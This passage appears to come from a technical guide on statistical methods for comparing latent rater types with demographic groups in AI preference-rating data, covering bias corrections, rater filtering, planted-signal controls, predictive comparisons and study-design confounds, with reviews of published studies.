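Latent class analysis, which sorts people into unobserved types by their answers, has better corrections than dividing by a cap. Vermunt (2010), in *Latent Class Modeling with Covariates*, describes the usual three-step procedure, which is to fit the types, assign each person to one, and relate the assignments to outside attributes. Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars showed in 2004 that this procedure underestimates the associations between types and attributes. *Three-step estimation of latent Markov models with covariates* (2014) finds the same bias in models where people can change type over time. The bias becomes negligible as the number of responses per person grows.

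The four blunt-or-diplomatic prompts show how the correction works. Hard assignment puts 18% of type 1 raters in cluster 2 and 8% of type 2 raters in cluster 1. If 80% of younger and 40% of older raters are truly type 1, cluster 1 will contain 67% of the younger raters and 38% of the older ones, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 29. In general, the share of group $g$ in cluster $s$ is

$$P(s\mid g)=\sum_k \pi_{k|g}\,P(s\mid k),$$

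where $\pi_{k|g}$ is the share of type $k$ in the group and $P(s\mid k)$ is the probability that a type $k$ rater lands in cluster $s$. The analyst can count the left side and estimate $P(s\mid k)$ from the fitted model, which leaves $\pi_{k|g}$ to solve for.

The Bolck–Croon–Hagenaars (BCH) method inverts the table of error rates and uses the result as weights. Here each rater in cluster 1 counts as 1.25 type 1 raters and −0.25 type 2 raters, while each rater in cluster 2 counts as 1.11 type 2 raters and −0.11 type 1 raters. The estimated share of type 1 among the younger raters is then 0.67 × 1.25 − 0.33 × 0.11 = 0.80, which is correct. Negative weights are normal in this method, but they can produce impossible estimates. In a group of 20 with one rater in cluster 1, the estimated share of type 1 would be about −5%.

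Vermunt's maximum-likelihood method avoids this by holding the error rates fixed and searching only among group shares between 0 and 1 for those that make the observed clusters most probable. The two-step method skips assignment and estimates the group shares directly from the choices, as the earlier test based on type probabilities did.

A joint model estimates the types and how the group label predicts them at the same time. Bakk and Kuha (2020), in *Relating latent class membership to external variables*, compare it with the stepwise methods. When the model is right, the joint estimates are slightly more precise, but adding or removing an attribute can change the types themselves. In their analysis of tolerance towards communists, racists, atheists and other groups in a US survey, the types changed so much under joint estimation that Bakk and Kuha did not report the results. The two-step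 and maximum-likelihood methods kept the types fixed and gave very similar conclusions about education and age.

| Method | What the last step does | What it assumes about the groups |
|---|---|---|
| BCH | Reweights the clusters by the inverted error rates | Error rates are the same in every group |
| Vermunt's maximum likelihood | Fits group shares to the clusters, with error rates fixed | Error rates are the same in every group |
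| Two-step | Fits group shares to the choices, with the types fixed | Each type has the same choice probabilities in every group |
| Joint model | Fits types and group shares together | The same, and misfit can alter the types themselves |

Assuming equal error rates across groups can leave a false difference between them when raters in one group made more choices than raters in the other. Suppose 80% of both age bands are type 1, but younger raters make 5 choices of the 60/40 kind and older raters make 25. Majority assignment puts 61% of the younger raters and 71% of the older ones in cluster 1, although the age bands don't differ. BCH with one overall error table would leave part of this false gap. Using a separate error table for each age band would remove it, as would the two-step method, which accounts for the number of choices each rater made.

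All four methods in their standard form also assume that, among raters of the same type, the group label has no further effect on the ratings. To check this, the analyst can compare each group's choices with those implied by its mix of types. In the example, the model implies that 70% of younger raters and 50% of older raters choose the blunt response on every prompt. If only 30% of older raters do so on one prompt, age directly affects choices on that prompt, and the model needs an extra term for it. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) includes such a check by age band before relying on Vermunt's method. Bakk and Kuha find the two-step method the most flexible for adding such terms.

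The methods also need ratings that separate the types reasonably well. Bakk and Kuha warn that stepwise estimates can be biased and more variable when entropy R² is below about 0.50. Even 25 choices of the 60/40 kind only reach 0.49. They recommend joint estimation most for such weak data because the attribute adds information about type, but warn that the attribute then strongly shapes the types. Joint estimation is therefore a poor way to test whether preferences alone recover the groups, and collecting more ratings is the better remedy.

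According to Bakk and Kuha, drawing each rater's type at random from the type probabilities works no better than assigning the most probable type without correction. Numeric attributes need more care than categorical ones. When Bakk and Kuha estimated the average income of people from high-status families, BCH gave about $45,000 and one version of the maximum-likelihood method gave about $113,000, probably because incomes are skewed and vary more in some classes than in others. BCH is the safest option for estimating average income or age by type.

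Morin, Legault and colleagues (2023) provide all of these approaches in *StepMix*, a free Python package. They suggest that people still use the uncorrected procedure partly because the commercial software that contained the corrections was expensive. The two-step method is probably the easiest to add to a reward model that reads text, since it needs only the probability of each rater's choices under each type.

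### Careless raters and unstable answers

The calculations so far assume that every rater has a type and follows it imperfectly, but some raters answer at random. If a share $c$ of each group does this, half of them land in each cluster and V is multiplied by a further factor of $1-c$. When $c$ is 20%, the cap of 0.57 for 15 choices drops to 0.46.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish noise caused by inattention, fatigue or unclear instructions from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. They recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies to reduce this noise before it enters the data. They argue that not all disagreement is meaningful, even in subjective tasks.

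Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a stable preference. They draw on survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In the PRISM dataset, they examined 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair scored by one rater. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One rater scored the same greeting and reply three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

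They found similar instability in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This result comes from only three pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

The finding that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs deserves less weight. It seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM shows raters several models' responses to the same prompt, so many of those pairs probably contain different responses. A rater with stable preferences would score a good response and a bad one differently.

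Ghafouri and colleagues also read 44 cases in which a rater scored the same exchange inconsistently. They classed 57% as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. The inconsistent scores for generic content such as greetings were all non-attitudes, while those for value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. For clustering, this suggests dropping uninformative items before dropping raters, because a rater who scores greetings inconsistently may still have firm views on politics.

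Consistent ratings can still mislead. A rater who always picks the first response will look reliable on repeated items unless the order changes. Two raters may also each answer consistently while one reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other reads it as "supportive". Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in preference datasets came from factors such as underspecified tasks or response style rather than simple noise. Even very stable clusters can therefore reflect two readings of the instructions.

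### What filtering removes

Removing raters who answer at random raises the cap, but a filter for noisy raters can also remove real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms rater by dividing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by how much randomly chosen sets of their ratings varied. Raters with below-median scores rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Filtering out the high scorers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

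Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But the measure doesn't use repeated items, so it can't cleanly separate inconsistency from fine distinctions between prompts. A perfectly consistent rater who judges only by severity, and gives mild and severe prompts about privacy very different scores, could get a ratio of 1, the value for random grouping. If lenient raters are the ones who reserve high scores for the worst prompts, the filter removes raters who share a way of judging harm, which could eliminate most of a latent type from a cluster analysis.

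Demographics barely predicted the inconsistency scores in a model of 97 PluriHarms raters, so this filter probably wouldn't remove many more people from one recorded group than from another, though other filters might. Removing more raters from one group does limited damage if the filter removes every type of rater within that group at the same rate. If a filter dropped half of the older raters in the 70/30 table regardless of cluster, V would fall from 0.40 to 0.38. The older group's results would also become less precise, and any total across groups would underrepresent them.

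Removing raters seriously distorts V when removal depends on the combination of group and type. Suppose 200 raters fall evenly into the four combinations of age band and type, so that V is 0. Removing 20 of the 50 older type 2 raters, and nobody else, raises V to 0.125. Filters based on agreement with other raters are especially risky. If a company recruits by country and rejects people who often disagree with others from their country, it removes the minority type in each country. In the 70/30 table, which has age bands instead of countries, dropping half of each band's minority would leave 70/15 and 15/70. V would rise from 0.40 to 0.65 even though nobody's preferences had changed.

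Attention checks and repeated items are safer criteria for filtering raters, because passing them doesn't depend on agreeing with anybody. The study should report how many raters the filter removed from each group and cluster, along with the overlap between groups and clusters before and after filtering. Alternatively, the analyst can keep all the raters and add a "careless" type to the mixture model, whose members have a 50% chance of choosing either response on every item. The model then gives erratic raters a high probability of being careless, and the analyst doesn't need a cut-off.

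### Planting a known signal

When an analysis finds no types, or none related to a known group, a positive control helps show whether the method could have found them. The analyst adds a known signal to the data and checks whether the method recovers it. Eldagla and colleagues give a good example of this.

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each person's reward function into a shared part and a personal part. For person $u$, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

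$$r_u(x,y)=\mathbf{e}(x,y)^\top B\,(\bar w+\delta_u),$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a list of numbers that represents the text, $B$ holds a few basic reward directions, $\bar w$ is the population's weighting of them and $\delta_u$ is the person's departure from it. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much the personal parts contribute to prediction.

Removing the personal parts of the fitted reward functions made no measurable difference for 200 people from Community Alignment, who made a median of 225 choices each. Held-out accuracy changed by 0.0007, compared with a variation of 0.0019 between runs. Weakening or removing the penalty on personal differences didn't help, and neither did restricting the analysis to people with at least 250 choices. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own fitted reward function predicted their choices about as well as another person's did.

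Eldagla and colleagues then tested the method on 60 synthetic users with known preferences. For 37% of the distinct response pairs, at least two users preferred opposite responses, so no single reward function could fit everybody. This time, a user's own fitted function predicted their held-out choices more accurately than another user's did, by 0.40. The method can therefore find personal preferences when they are strong and it has ample data, here 240 choices per user including the test set.

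PRISM has far less data per person, so they also tested the method by adding an artificial signal to PRISM itself. They divided users into two groups, removed any existing preference along one direction in the text representation, and gave the groups opposite preferences along it. With 15 choices per user, held-out accuracy was 0.54 without the added signal. With a signal half the size of the typical difference between a chosen and a rejected response, accuracy rose to 0.83, and the method matched 99% of users to the correct group.

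As a negative control, Eldagla and colleagues flipped each choice at random and refitted the model. The shared reward function then predicted held-out choices no better than chance. They also found that the published code for LoRe mistakenly formatted chosen and rejected responses differently, so the model could recognise the rejected response by its brackets and quotation marks. Correcting the error reduced the model's accuracy from about 0.98 to 0.59.

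Together these controls make it unlikely that PRISM contains two opposed camps as distinct as the planted ones, at least along a direction that this text representation captures. Raters could still have preferences that are weaker, limited to certain topics, or not encoded by the representation. The only other planted strength was eight times larger, so the smallest detectable signal remains unknown. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns what the method can recover from these data and doesn't show that individual preferences are absent.

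The null result also doesn't rule out differences between known groups. Fifteen choices may be too few to estimate how one person departs from the average, but an average over a known group pools the choices of hundreds of people. If two groups of 500 choose a response 60% and 40% of the time, the 20-point gap is more than six standard errors. A clustering of PRISM users based on the personal parts alone would probably be mostly noise, so a mismatch with country would not be evidence about whether countries differ.

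An analyst comparing clusters with known groups can run the same kind of control on their own data. They pick some items at random, replace the raters' choices on those items so that one known group favours a given response 60% of the time and the other 40%, and rerun the entire analysis, including any filtering and the choice of the number of clusters. Repeating this at 55%, 70% and 80% shows how large a group difference has to be before it shows up in the clusters.

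## Comparing predictions from latent types and group labels

A cluster can match no recorded group and still predict ratings better than any group label does. To test this, the analyst gives a model different information about each rater and compares how well it predicts held-out ratings. The comparison also shows whether the label contains information about a rater's choices that the cluster lacks, which the contingency table can't show.

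### Five models for the same ratings

The models in this comparison all predict the same held-out ratings and differ only in which information about the rater they use. The table shows how they would perform in two of the earlier examples, ignoring the few raters whom a real model would assign to the wrong cluster. In one, 100 raters judge pairs about tone and pairs about politics, and tone preference is unrelated to party. In the other, all the pairs are about tone, and party determines tone preference.

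| Model | What it uses about the rater | Log loss, tone unrelated to party | Log loss, party determines tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rater information | Nothing | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Group label | Party | 0.597 | 0.500 |
| Latent type | Cluster | 0.597 | 0.500 |
| Both | Party and cluster | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Individual | Parameters fitted to that rater alone | 0.500 at best | 0.500 at best |

Log loss is the average penalty for the probability that a model gave to what the rater actually did:

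$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)}\ln p(y_{ij}),$$

where the sum covers the $n$ held-out ratings. If a model gives a response a probability of 80%, the penalty is 0.22 when the rater chooses it and 1.61 when the rater doesn't. For raters who really do choose it 80% of the time, the average is 0.50. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693.

Predictive information is the fall in log loss from knowing something about the rater:

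$$I(\text{label})=L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{label}}.$$

When party is unrelated to tone, the label and the type each provide 0.096 nats. Sorensen and colleagues measure this quantity by fine-tuning the same language model twice, with and without a description of the rater, and comparing the two losses on raters excluded from both training sets. The result depends on the model as well as the description, since a weak model may fail to use information that a stronger one would. It can also be negative if the model learns patterns that don't hold for new ratings.

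The most useful comparisons are with the model given both the type and the label. The difference $L_{\text{type}}-L_{\text{both}}$ measures what the label adds to the type, and $L_{\text{label}}-L_{\text{both}}$ measures what the type adds to the label. When party is unrelated to tone, each adds 0.096 nats to the other, so they contain entirely separate information. When party determines tone, neither adds anything. Comparing only the label model with the type model would show a tie in both cases.

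The model that uses both latent type and group label needs a separate label effect for each item. Party matters only for the political pairs, so a single party term added to every prediction would miss most of its effect.

Any further gain from the individual model reflects stable preferences that neither the type nor the label captures. But with a dozen noisy choices per rater, the individual model may fit the noise and predict worse than a type shared by hundreds of people. This may be one reason personal parts added nothing measurable in Reward Basis Decomposition.

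Accuracy is the share of ratings for which the model's most probable answer is correct. It is easier to explain than log loss but misses small improvements. If a model's confidence in the correct response rises from 52% to 58%, the model has learned something about the rater, but its accuracy stays the same.

### Which ratings to hold out

The choice of held-out ratings affects the comparison as much as the choice of models does.

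| Split | Group label | Latent type | Individual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, known raters | Available | Assigned from the rater's training ratings | Available |
| New raters with a few ratings | Available | Assigned from those few ratings | Has to adapt to those few ratings |
| New raters with no ratings | Available | Unknown, so only the overall shares help | No information |

Unlike a group label, a latent type can only be assigned using some of the rater's own ratings. A study should therefore report how many ratings it used to assign each rater, and ideally repeat the comparison with different numbers of ratings. To test new raters, the analyst fits the types on the training raters, holds them fixed, assigns each new rater a type from, for example, five ratings, and predicts the rest. The ratings used for assignment can't also count as held-out, because the type was chosen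 to fit them and will seem to predict them well.

For a new rater with no ratings, the model could predict the type from the label. But its predictions would then vary only with the label, so it would be another version of the label model.

Ratings from one conversation should stay on one side of the train-test split. If a PRISM rater scores four responses to one prompt at 80, 60, 40 and 20, these scores produce six preference pairs. A model trained on "80 beats 60" and "60 beats 40" can then predict "80 beats 40" without learning anything general about the rater. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs this way, and its median PRISM rater has 22 pairs from only five conversations. The later turns of a PRISM conversation also depend on the first, because the rater continues with the model they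 scored highest.

Some studies go further by testing each model on raters who were absent from its training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* did this with reward models trained on 25 subsets of each dataset. On Community Alignment, predictions were much worse for unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Most of these people came from a second recruitment wave, and the models seem to have memorised their choices instead of learning something that carried over to similar people. Having the same raters in both the training and test data would have hidden this.

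The number of clusters should also match the number of groups. Eight clusters have an advantage over a two-way attribute such as voter or non-voter because they divide people more finely. Combining attributes until there are as many groups as clusters removes this advantage, but it can create groups so small that the label identifies individual people. Reducing the number of clusters to the number of values of the attribute is safer.

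### How the winner changes between five and seven choices

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, which choose the blunt response 60% and 40% of the time. There are also two equally large age bands, and 70% of younger raters are the first type while 70% of older raters are the second. Age affects choices only through type. A younger rater then chooses the blunt response 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time, and an older rater 46%. Knowing the age band lowers the loss by 0.0032 nats per choice, from 0.6931 to 0.6899.

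The model assigns each rater to a cluster by the majority of their earlier choices, then predicts a new choice from that cluster's average behaviour. After five choices, 68.3% of raters are in the right cluster, so members of cluster 1 choose the blunt response 53.7% of the time, and knowing a rater's cluster provides 0.0027 nats of information about the new choice. After seven choices, 71.0% are in the right cluster, and the information rises to 0.0035 nats.

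| Choices used to assign each rater | Label | Cluster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0.0032 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 0.0051 |
| 7 | 0.0032 | 0.0035 | 0.0058 |
| 25 | 0.0032 | 0.0096 | 0.0106 |
| True type known | 0.0032 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |

A researcher who collected five choices per rater would report that age predicts preferences better than latent types do, but would report the opposite with seven choices per rater, even if the raters' preferences were the same. The age label and the cluster are both imperfect guesses at a rater's type. The label is right for 70% of raters however many choices they make, so the cluster predicts better once majority assignment is right for more than 70%. If 80% of each age band were one type, the cluster would need 17 choices per rater to predict better than the label.

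Using each rater's type probabilities instead of hard assignment also moves the crossing point. The type then provides 0.0029 nats after four choices and 0.0035 after five, so it predicts better than the group label after five choices instead of seven. Hard assignment does worse because it ignores how uncertain each rater's type is.

In this example, age affects preferences only through type. Yet the last column shows that after five choices, adding the age band to the cluster improves the prediction by about 0.002 nats, which could be mistaken for evidence that age has its own effect. The label helps because it corrects some of the model's errors in assigning raters to types. Its contribution falls to 0.001 nats after 25 choices and disappears when the type is known exactly. An analyst who wants to show that a label matters beyond type should therefore check that its contribution persists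 as the number of ratings per rater grows.

Accuracy would mislead the analyst in a different way, by not showing that the cluster improves the predictions. After five choices, the model that uses both cluster and label is right 54.0% of the time, the same as the model that uses only the label. When the two disagree, the cluster isn't reliable enough to outweigh the label, so adding it never changes the most probable answer. The log loss still improves, because the model becomes more confident when cluster and label agree and less confident when they don't.

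All these differences are small. A study would need about 140,000 held-out choices for the gap of 0.0005 nats after five choices to be twice its standard error, even if the choices were independent. Most published comparisons have far less data, which matters little when the gap is large but makes a small advantage for either model hard to trust. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the confidence interval for a difference between two models should come from resampling whole raters.

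### Clusters against the best attribute

*Value Profiles*, by Sorensen and colleagues, is the fullest published comparison of this kind. They used a language model to describe each rater's values from some of that rater's ratings, and trained a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the rest. The number of ratings used for each description was random. The six datasets covered US and UK opinions, hate speech, toxicity, moral judgements and PRISM's chat preferences. In each dataset, they used half the raters for training and half for testing, with five random splits.

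Showing the model a rater's own past ratings generally gave the best predictions. Value profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in those ratings on the four large datasets. Demographic attributes, even combined, made little difference except on OpinionQA, where they predicted better than the profiles. OpinionQA's questions come from a political opinion survey, and the demographic attributes include political affiliation.

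To form clusters, the researchers searched 100 candidate profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted the training raters when each rater was matched to the most suitable one. They then assigned each new rater to the profile with the lowest loss on some of that rater's own ratings. They could compare the clusters with the best single attribute on three large datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Average ratings per rater | Best single attribute | Number of clusters that beat it |
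|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | About 10,000 | 73 | Ideology | 4 |
| Hate speech | 864 | 43 | Religiosity | 4 |
| DICES | 160 | About 400 | Country | 2 |

Each comparison used no more clusters than the attribute had values, so the clusters didn't predict better because there were more of them. The comparison favored the labels in one respect, because the researchers picked whichever attribute performed best. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable rater information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA, and eight did about as well as giving every rater a separate profile.

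However, the clusters had much more data about each rater. On average, about half of each rater's ratings went into the description and the cluster assignment, which is roughly 200 ratings per person on DICES, 37 on OpinionQA and 21 on hate speech. The attribute models used none of the new rater's ratings. The result is good evidence that a long record of someone's toxicity ratings predicts their next one better than their country does, but not that a cluster would predict better than country for a rater with three ratings, which is closer to the number most chatbot users who ever click on a preference would have. Sorensen and colleagues leave the effect of the number of ratings to future work.

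Four clusters predicted better than ideology alone, but they would probably predict worse than all the attributes together. This is because, on OpinionQA, the full set of attributes predicted better than individual profiles, which eight clusters only roughly matched.

Clusters predicted better than the best attribute on both OpinionQA and DICES, but only the OpinionQA clusters resembled a recorded group. An analyst could not have distinguished the two cases from the losses alone.

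Combining profiles with demographics generally gave the best predictions. Demographics may affect ratings in ways the profiles miss, or they may correct errors in the profiles, as age did in the example above. Repeating the comparison with more and more ratings per rater would help distinguish these explanations.

### Recognising people by their attributes

Group labels can improve predictions for known raters without telling the model anything about the group, because a combination of labels can identify one person. If a dataset includes only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, a model that receives these four attributes can use them to identify her and learn how she rates. It will then predict her new ratings well, although it has learned nothing about Hispanic women, people in their forties or graduates in general.

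Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested for this directly. They combined five datasets containing 147,648 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with the rater's ID number, and the text with both the demographics and the ID number. These inputs correspond to four of the five models above, with the rater's identity replacing the latent type. They trained each version 30 times from different random starts.

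When raters the model had seen in training rated new texts, including their attributes consistently improved predictions in all five tasks. Including each rater's identification number improved predictions much more, and adding attributes to the number made no substantial difference. For raters the model had never seen, attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how women or older people tend to rate, at least some of that should have carried over to unseen raters in those groups.

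They then compared known raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set with known raters who had the most common combinations. Attributes helped most for raters with unique combinations and gave no consistent or substantial gain for those with the most common ones. This is strong evidence that the model mainly used attributes to recognise individuals.

The attributes may still contain information despite this result. The measure was macro-averaged F1, which, like accuracy, changes only when the most probable answer changes, so a small shift in probabilities might not have affected it. All the raters were from the United States, so country could not improve the predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that demographic effects on these tasks may be small. They also point to earlier work by Fleisig and colleagues, in which attributes predicted individual ratings better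 than identification numbers did, and identification numbers predicted them worse than the text alone.

### Models that report gains from demographics

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model, DeM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts and uses two or three of them for each prediction, chosen partly by the rater's demographics. This is meant to let each expert specialise in a way of judging texts that people from similar groups may share. On a toxicity dataset with 17,172 raters, DeM-MoE had a lower average error than every competing model for every demographic group. It was also among the best models for most groups on offensiveness and on patients' perceptions of doctors. It did worse than the best model on safety, where demographics had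 little relation to the ratings.

The experiment doesn't isolate what the labels contribute, though. DeM-MoE receives a learned representation of each individual rater alongside the demographics. The researchers split the data by text, so 85% to 92% of raters overlapped between training and test sets in four of the five datasets. Many of the attribute combinations are also close to being names:

| Dataset | Raters | Combinations of attributes | Raters per combination |
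|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 262 | 177 | 1.5 |
| Politeness | 506 | 293 | 1.7 |
| Doctor–patient communication | 589 | 478 | 1.2 |
| Safety | 123 | 48 | 2.6 |
| Toxicity | 17,172 | 2,523 | 6.8 |

The 262 people have only 177 different combinations, so at least 92 of them must have one that nobody else shares. In the doctor–patient data, the same is true of at least 367 out of 589. A model could therefore recognise many raters even without a separate representation of each one.

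The toxicity data provide the most interesting evidence because only 40% of raters overlapped between the training and test sets. DeM-MoE gives every unseen rater the same default representation, so it can't predict their ratings well by recognizing them individually. Reporting the loss for unseen raters alone, with and without demographics, would show whether the labels help. Beating the competing models doesn't show this, because the closest one, jury learning, also uses the text, the rater and the rater's groups. Outperforming it is evidence for DeM-MoE's routing between experts.

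*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) describes DiADEM, a model that learns a weight for each demographic attribute. Its training objective includes predicting how much raters will disagree about each item. On DICES and on VOICED, a dataset about political offence, it outperformed both prompted language models and other neural models. Its predictions of disagreement on DICES correlated at 0.75 with actual disagreement. Race and age had the largest weights on both datasets.

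A correlation of 0.75 is impressive for predicting which conversations will divide people, but much of it may come from the conversation itself. A model could learn that jokes about religion divide raters without knowing which raters will object. Similarly, a large weight on race means that the model relied on race, but including race could still have reduced held-out loss only slightly, especially if age or education could have replaced it. The ladder of models, retrained first with all demographics removed and then with only race removed, would settle both points.

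Two other recent models have the same limitation, because their main comparison is between ways of using demographics. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) trains representations of raters' attributes together with the predictions, and outperforms the standard method of attaching the attributes to the text. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, report better toxicity detection at the group level. Their model needs only group membership, so identifying individual raters is much less of a concern. But predicting what a group tends to say is easier than predicting what one member will say, because individual differences average out, so a label that is very useful for group predictions can be nearly useless for individual ones.

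Prompting a model with rater attributes, without training it on the raters, seems even less reliable. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) finds that adding more attributes to the prompt can reduce agreement between a language model and human raters.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most of the reported gains are for raters the model has already seen, or over other models that also use information about the rater. *Beyond Demographics* remains the cleaner test of whether group labels help with raters the model hasn't seen, and it found that they barely do for four common attributes across five tasks. The toxicity result for DeM-MoE leaves open the possibility that a model might learn group patterns from thousands of raters that it couldn't learn from a few hundred.

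### Personal and pooled models on PRISM

Ryan and colleagues compared several methods on PRISM choices, using different raters for training and testing. Their benchmark kept only raters with at least five preference pairs and only pairs on which five language models disagreed strongly. One method, PAL, is close to a latent type model. It learns a few preference prototypes and represents each rater as a weighted mix of them.

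| Method | Accuracy, 3B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no rater information | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Prompted judge with demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| PAL, trained on raters' choices | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with personas | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The methods in the table had different amounts of training on these data, so the table does not show that types are better than demographics or that ignoring the rater is best of all. The first two methods had no training on these data, PAL had some, and the pooled reward model had more, because it could also learn from the choices that the benchmark filtered out. The 10-point gap between PAL and the pooled model with 8 billion parameters therefore combines the effect of rater information with the effect of extra training data.

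The last two rows come closest to a fair comparison, since they use the same kind of reward model with and without information about the rater. The personas are short descriptions that a language model inferred from each rater's earlier choices. Adding them lowered accuracy slightly for both models but raised it from 63.5% to 64.0% for a third model with 70 billion parameters. All three changes are within the margin of error of about 1.7 points, so with this little data per rater, adding information about the rater did not measurably improve the reward model's predictions.

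Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in *PRISM-X* by bringing back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years later. The participants talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the second was that model after further training on everyone's PRISM choices. The third also learned a personal representation of each participant, as a weighted mix of shared components. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt, based either on demographics alone or on a summary that included their past choices.

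| Chatbot | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with original model, 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's choices, and the personal representation added only 1.5 points. That addition was statistically significant for ratings but not for rankings after a full conversation. The 1.5-point gap between the pooled and personal models is a difference in how much people liked the responses, not in how well the models predicted their choices, and either can improve without the other.

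The poor result for descriptions is weak evidence against demographics, because the prompted chatbots wrote the shortest first responses and participants tended to prefer longer ones. Their first responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 355 for the two trained ones. After adjustment for length, the prompted chatbots no longer did significantly worse in choices and rankings, while the personally trained model kept a significant advantage over the original.

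The study also provides a rough ceiling for prediction. Participants both rated and ranked the four chatbots after each conversation, and they ranked their highest-rated chatbot first in only 68.8% of cases. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, received each participant's demographics, stated preferences and values along with the real conversations, and identified the favourite in 40.1% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. With this information, the model closed about a third of the gap between chance and participants' own consistency. A comparison of labels and types should report such a ceiling where possible, because a small gain can be a large share of the improvement available.

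### Why equal accuracy doesn't show equal membership

In the worked example, the label and the cluster predict almost equally well after five to seven choices, each with an accuracy of about 54%. But only 57% to 58% of raters are in the cluster that corresponds to their age band, and V is about 0.15. The two models make a similar number of mistakes, but many of these are about different people, which an average over all raters doesn't show.

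Adding one grouping to a model that already uses the other is a better check, but it has to be done in both directions. Adding the age band to a model that uses the true type does not improve its predictions, although 30% of each band belongs to the other type. Adding the type to a model that uses the age band lowers the loss by 0.017 nats, which is the only sign in the losses that the two groupings differ.

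The case for a match is much stronger if a rater's cluster and group label each predict choices alone, but neither improves predictions made from the other. With two groups and two clusters, this result is conclusive in principle. Suppose both clusters contained younger and older raters. If cluster made no difference within an age band and age made no difference within a cluster, all four combinations would have the same choice probabilities, and neither cluster nor age could predict anything. With more groups, the clusters and groups can still differ in detail. Four countries that fall into two clusters would pass the test if the countries within each cluster had identical preferences.

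Real data can't show that a contribution is exactly zero, and when losses are as small as those in the example, even a substantial mismatch could go unnoticed. A contingency table shows the mismatch directly, and an analyst who has fitted these models already has everything needed to make one.

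## How a study's design can create apparent alignment

A contingency table can show a close match between clusters and known groups even when all the raters have the same preferences. This happens when something else, such as the items people saw, differs between the groups and also affects the clusters.

### Different items for different groups

Suppose 200 raters with identical preferences score chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Batch 1 contains good responses, which everybody scores at about 4, and batch 2 contains weaker ones, which everybody scores at about 3. An analyst who clusters raters by their average score will simply recover the batches. If 90 of the 100 raters in group A received batch 1 and 90 of the 100 in group B received batch 2, the table looks like this:

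| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 10 |
| Group B | 10 | 90 |

The ARI is 0.64 and V is 0.80. But everyone who received batch 1 is in cluster 1, whichever group they belong to, so group and cluster are unrelated within each batch. A much smaller imbalance can also mislead. If each batch had been split 60/40 between the groups instead of 90/10, V would be 0.20, and an ordinary permutation test would give a p-value below 0.01.

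Filling in missing ratings with zeros has the same effect, because it makes raters who skipped the same items look alike. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring the agreement between two annotators only on items that both of them labelled. When two annotators have no items in common, their agreement is undefined, and setting it to zero would again make annotators cluster by the batch of items they labelled.

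Batches are common in crowdsourced data. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes a toxicity dataset of 107,620 comments, split into batches of 20, in which the same raters labelled every comment in a batch. When the researchers resampled whole batches, they needed two to five times as many ratings to tell two AI models apart as when they ignored the batches, which suggests that ratings within a batch are substantially correlated. DICES-350, a smaller set of safety ratings, doesn't have this problem because all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations.

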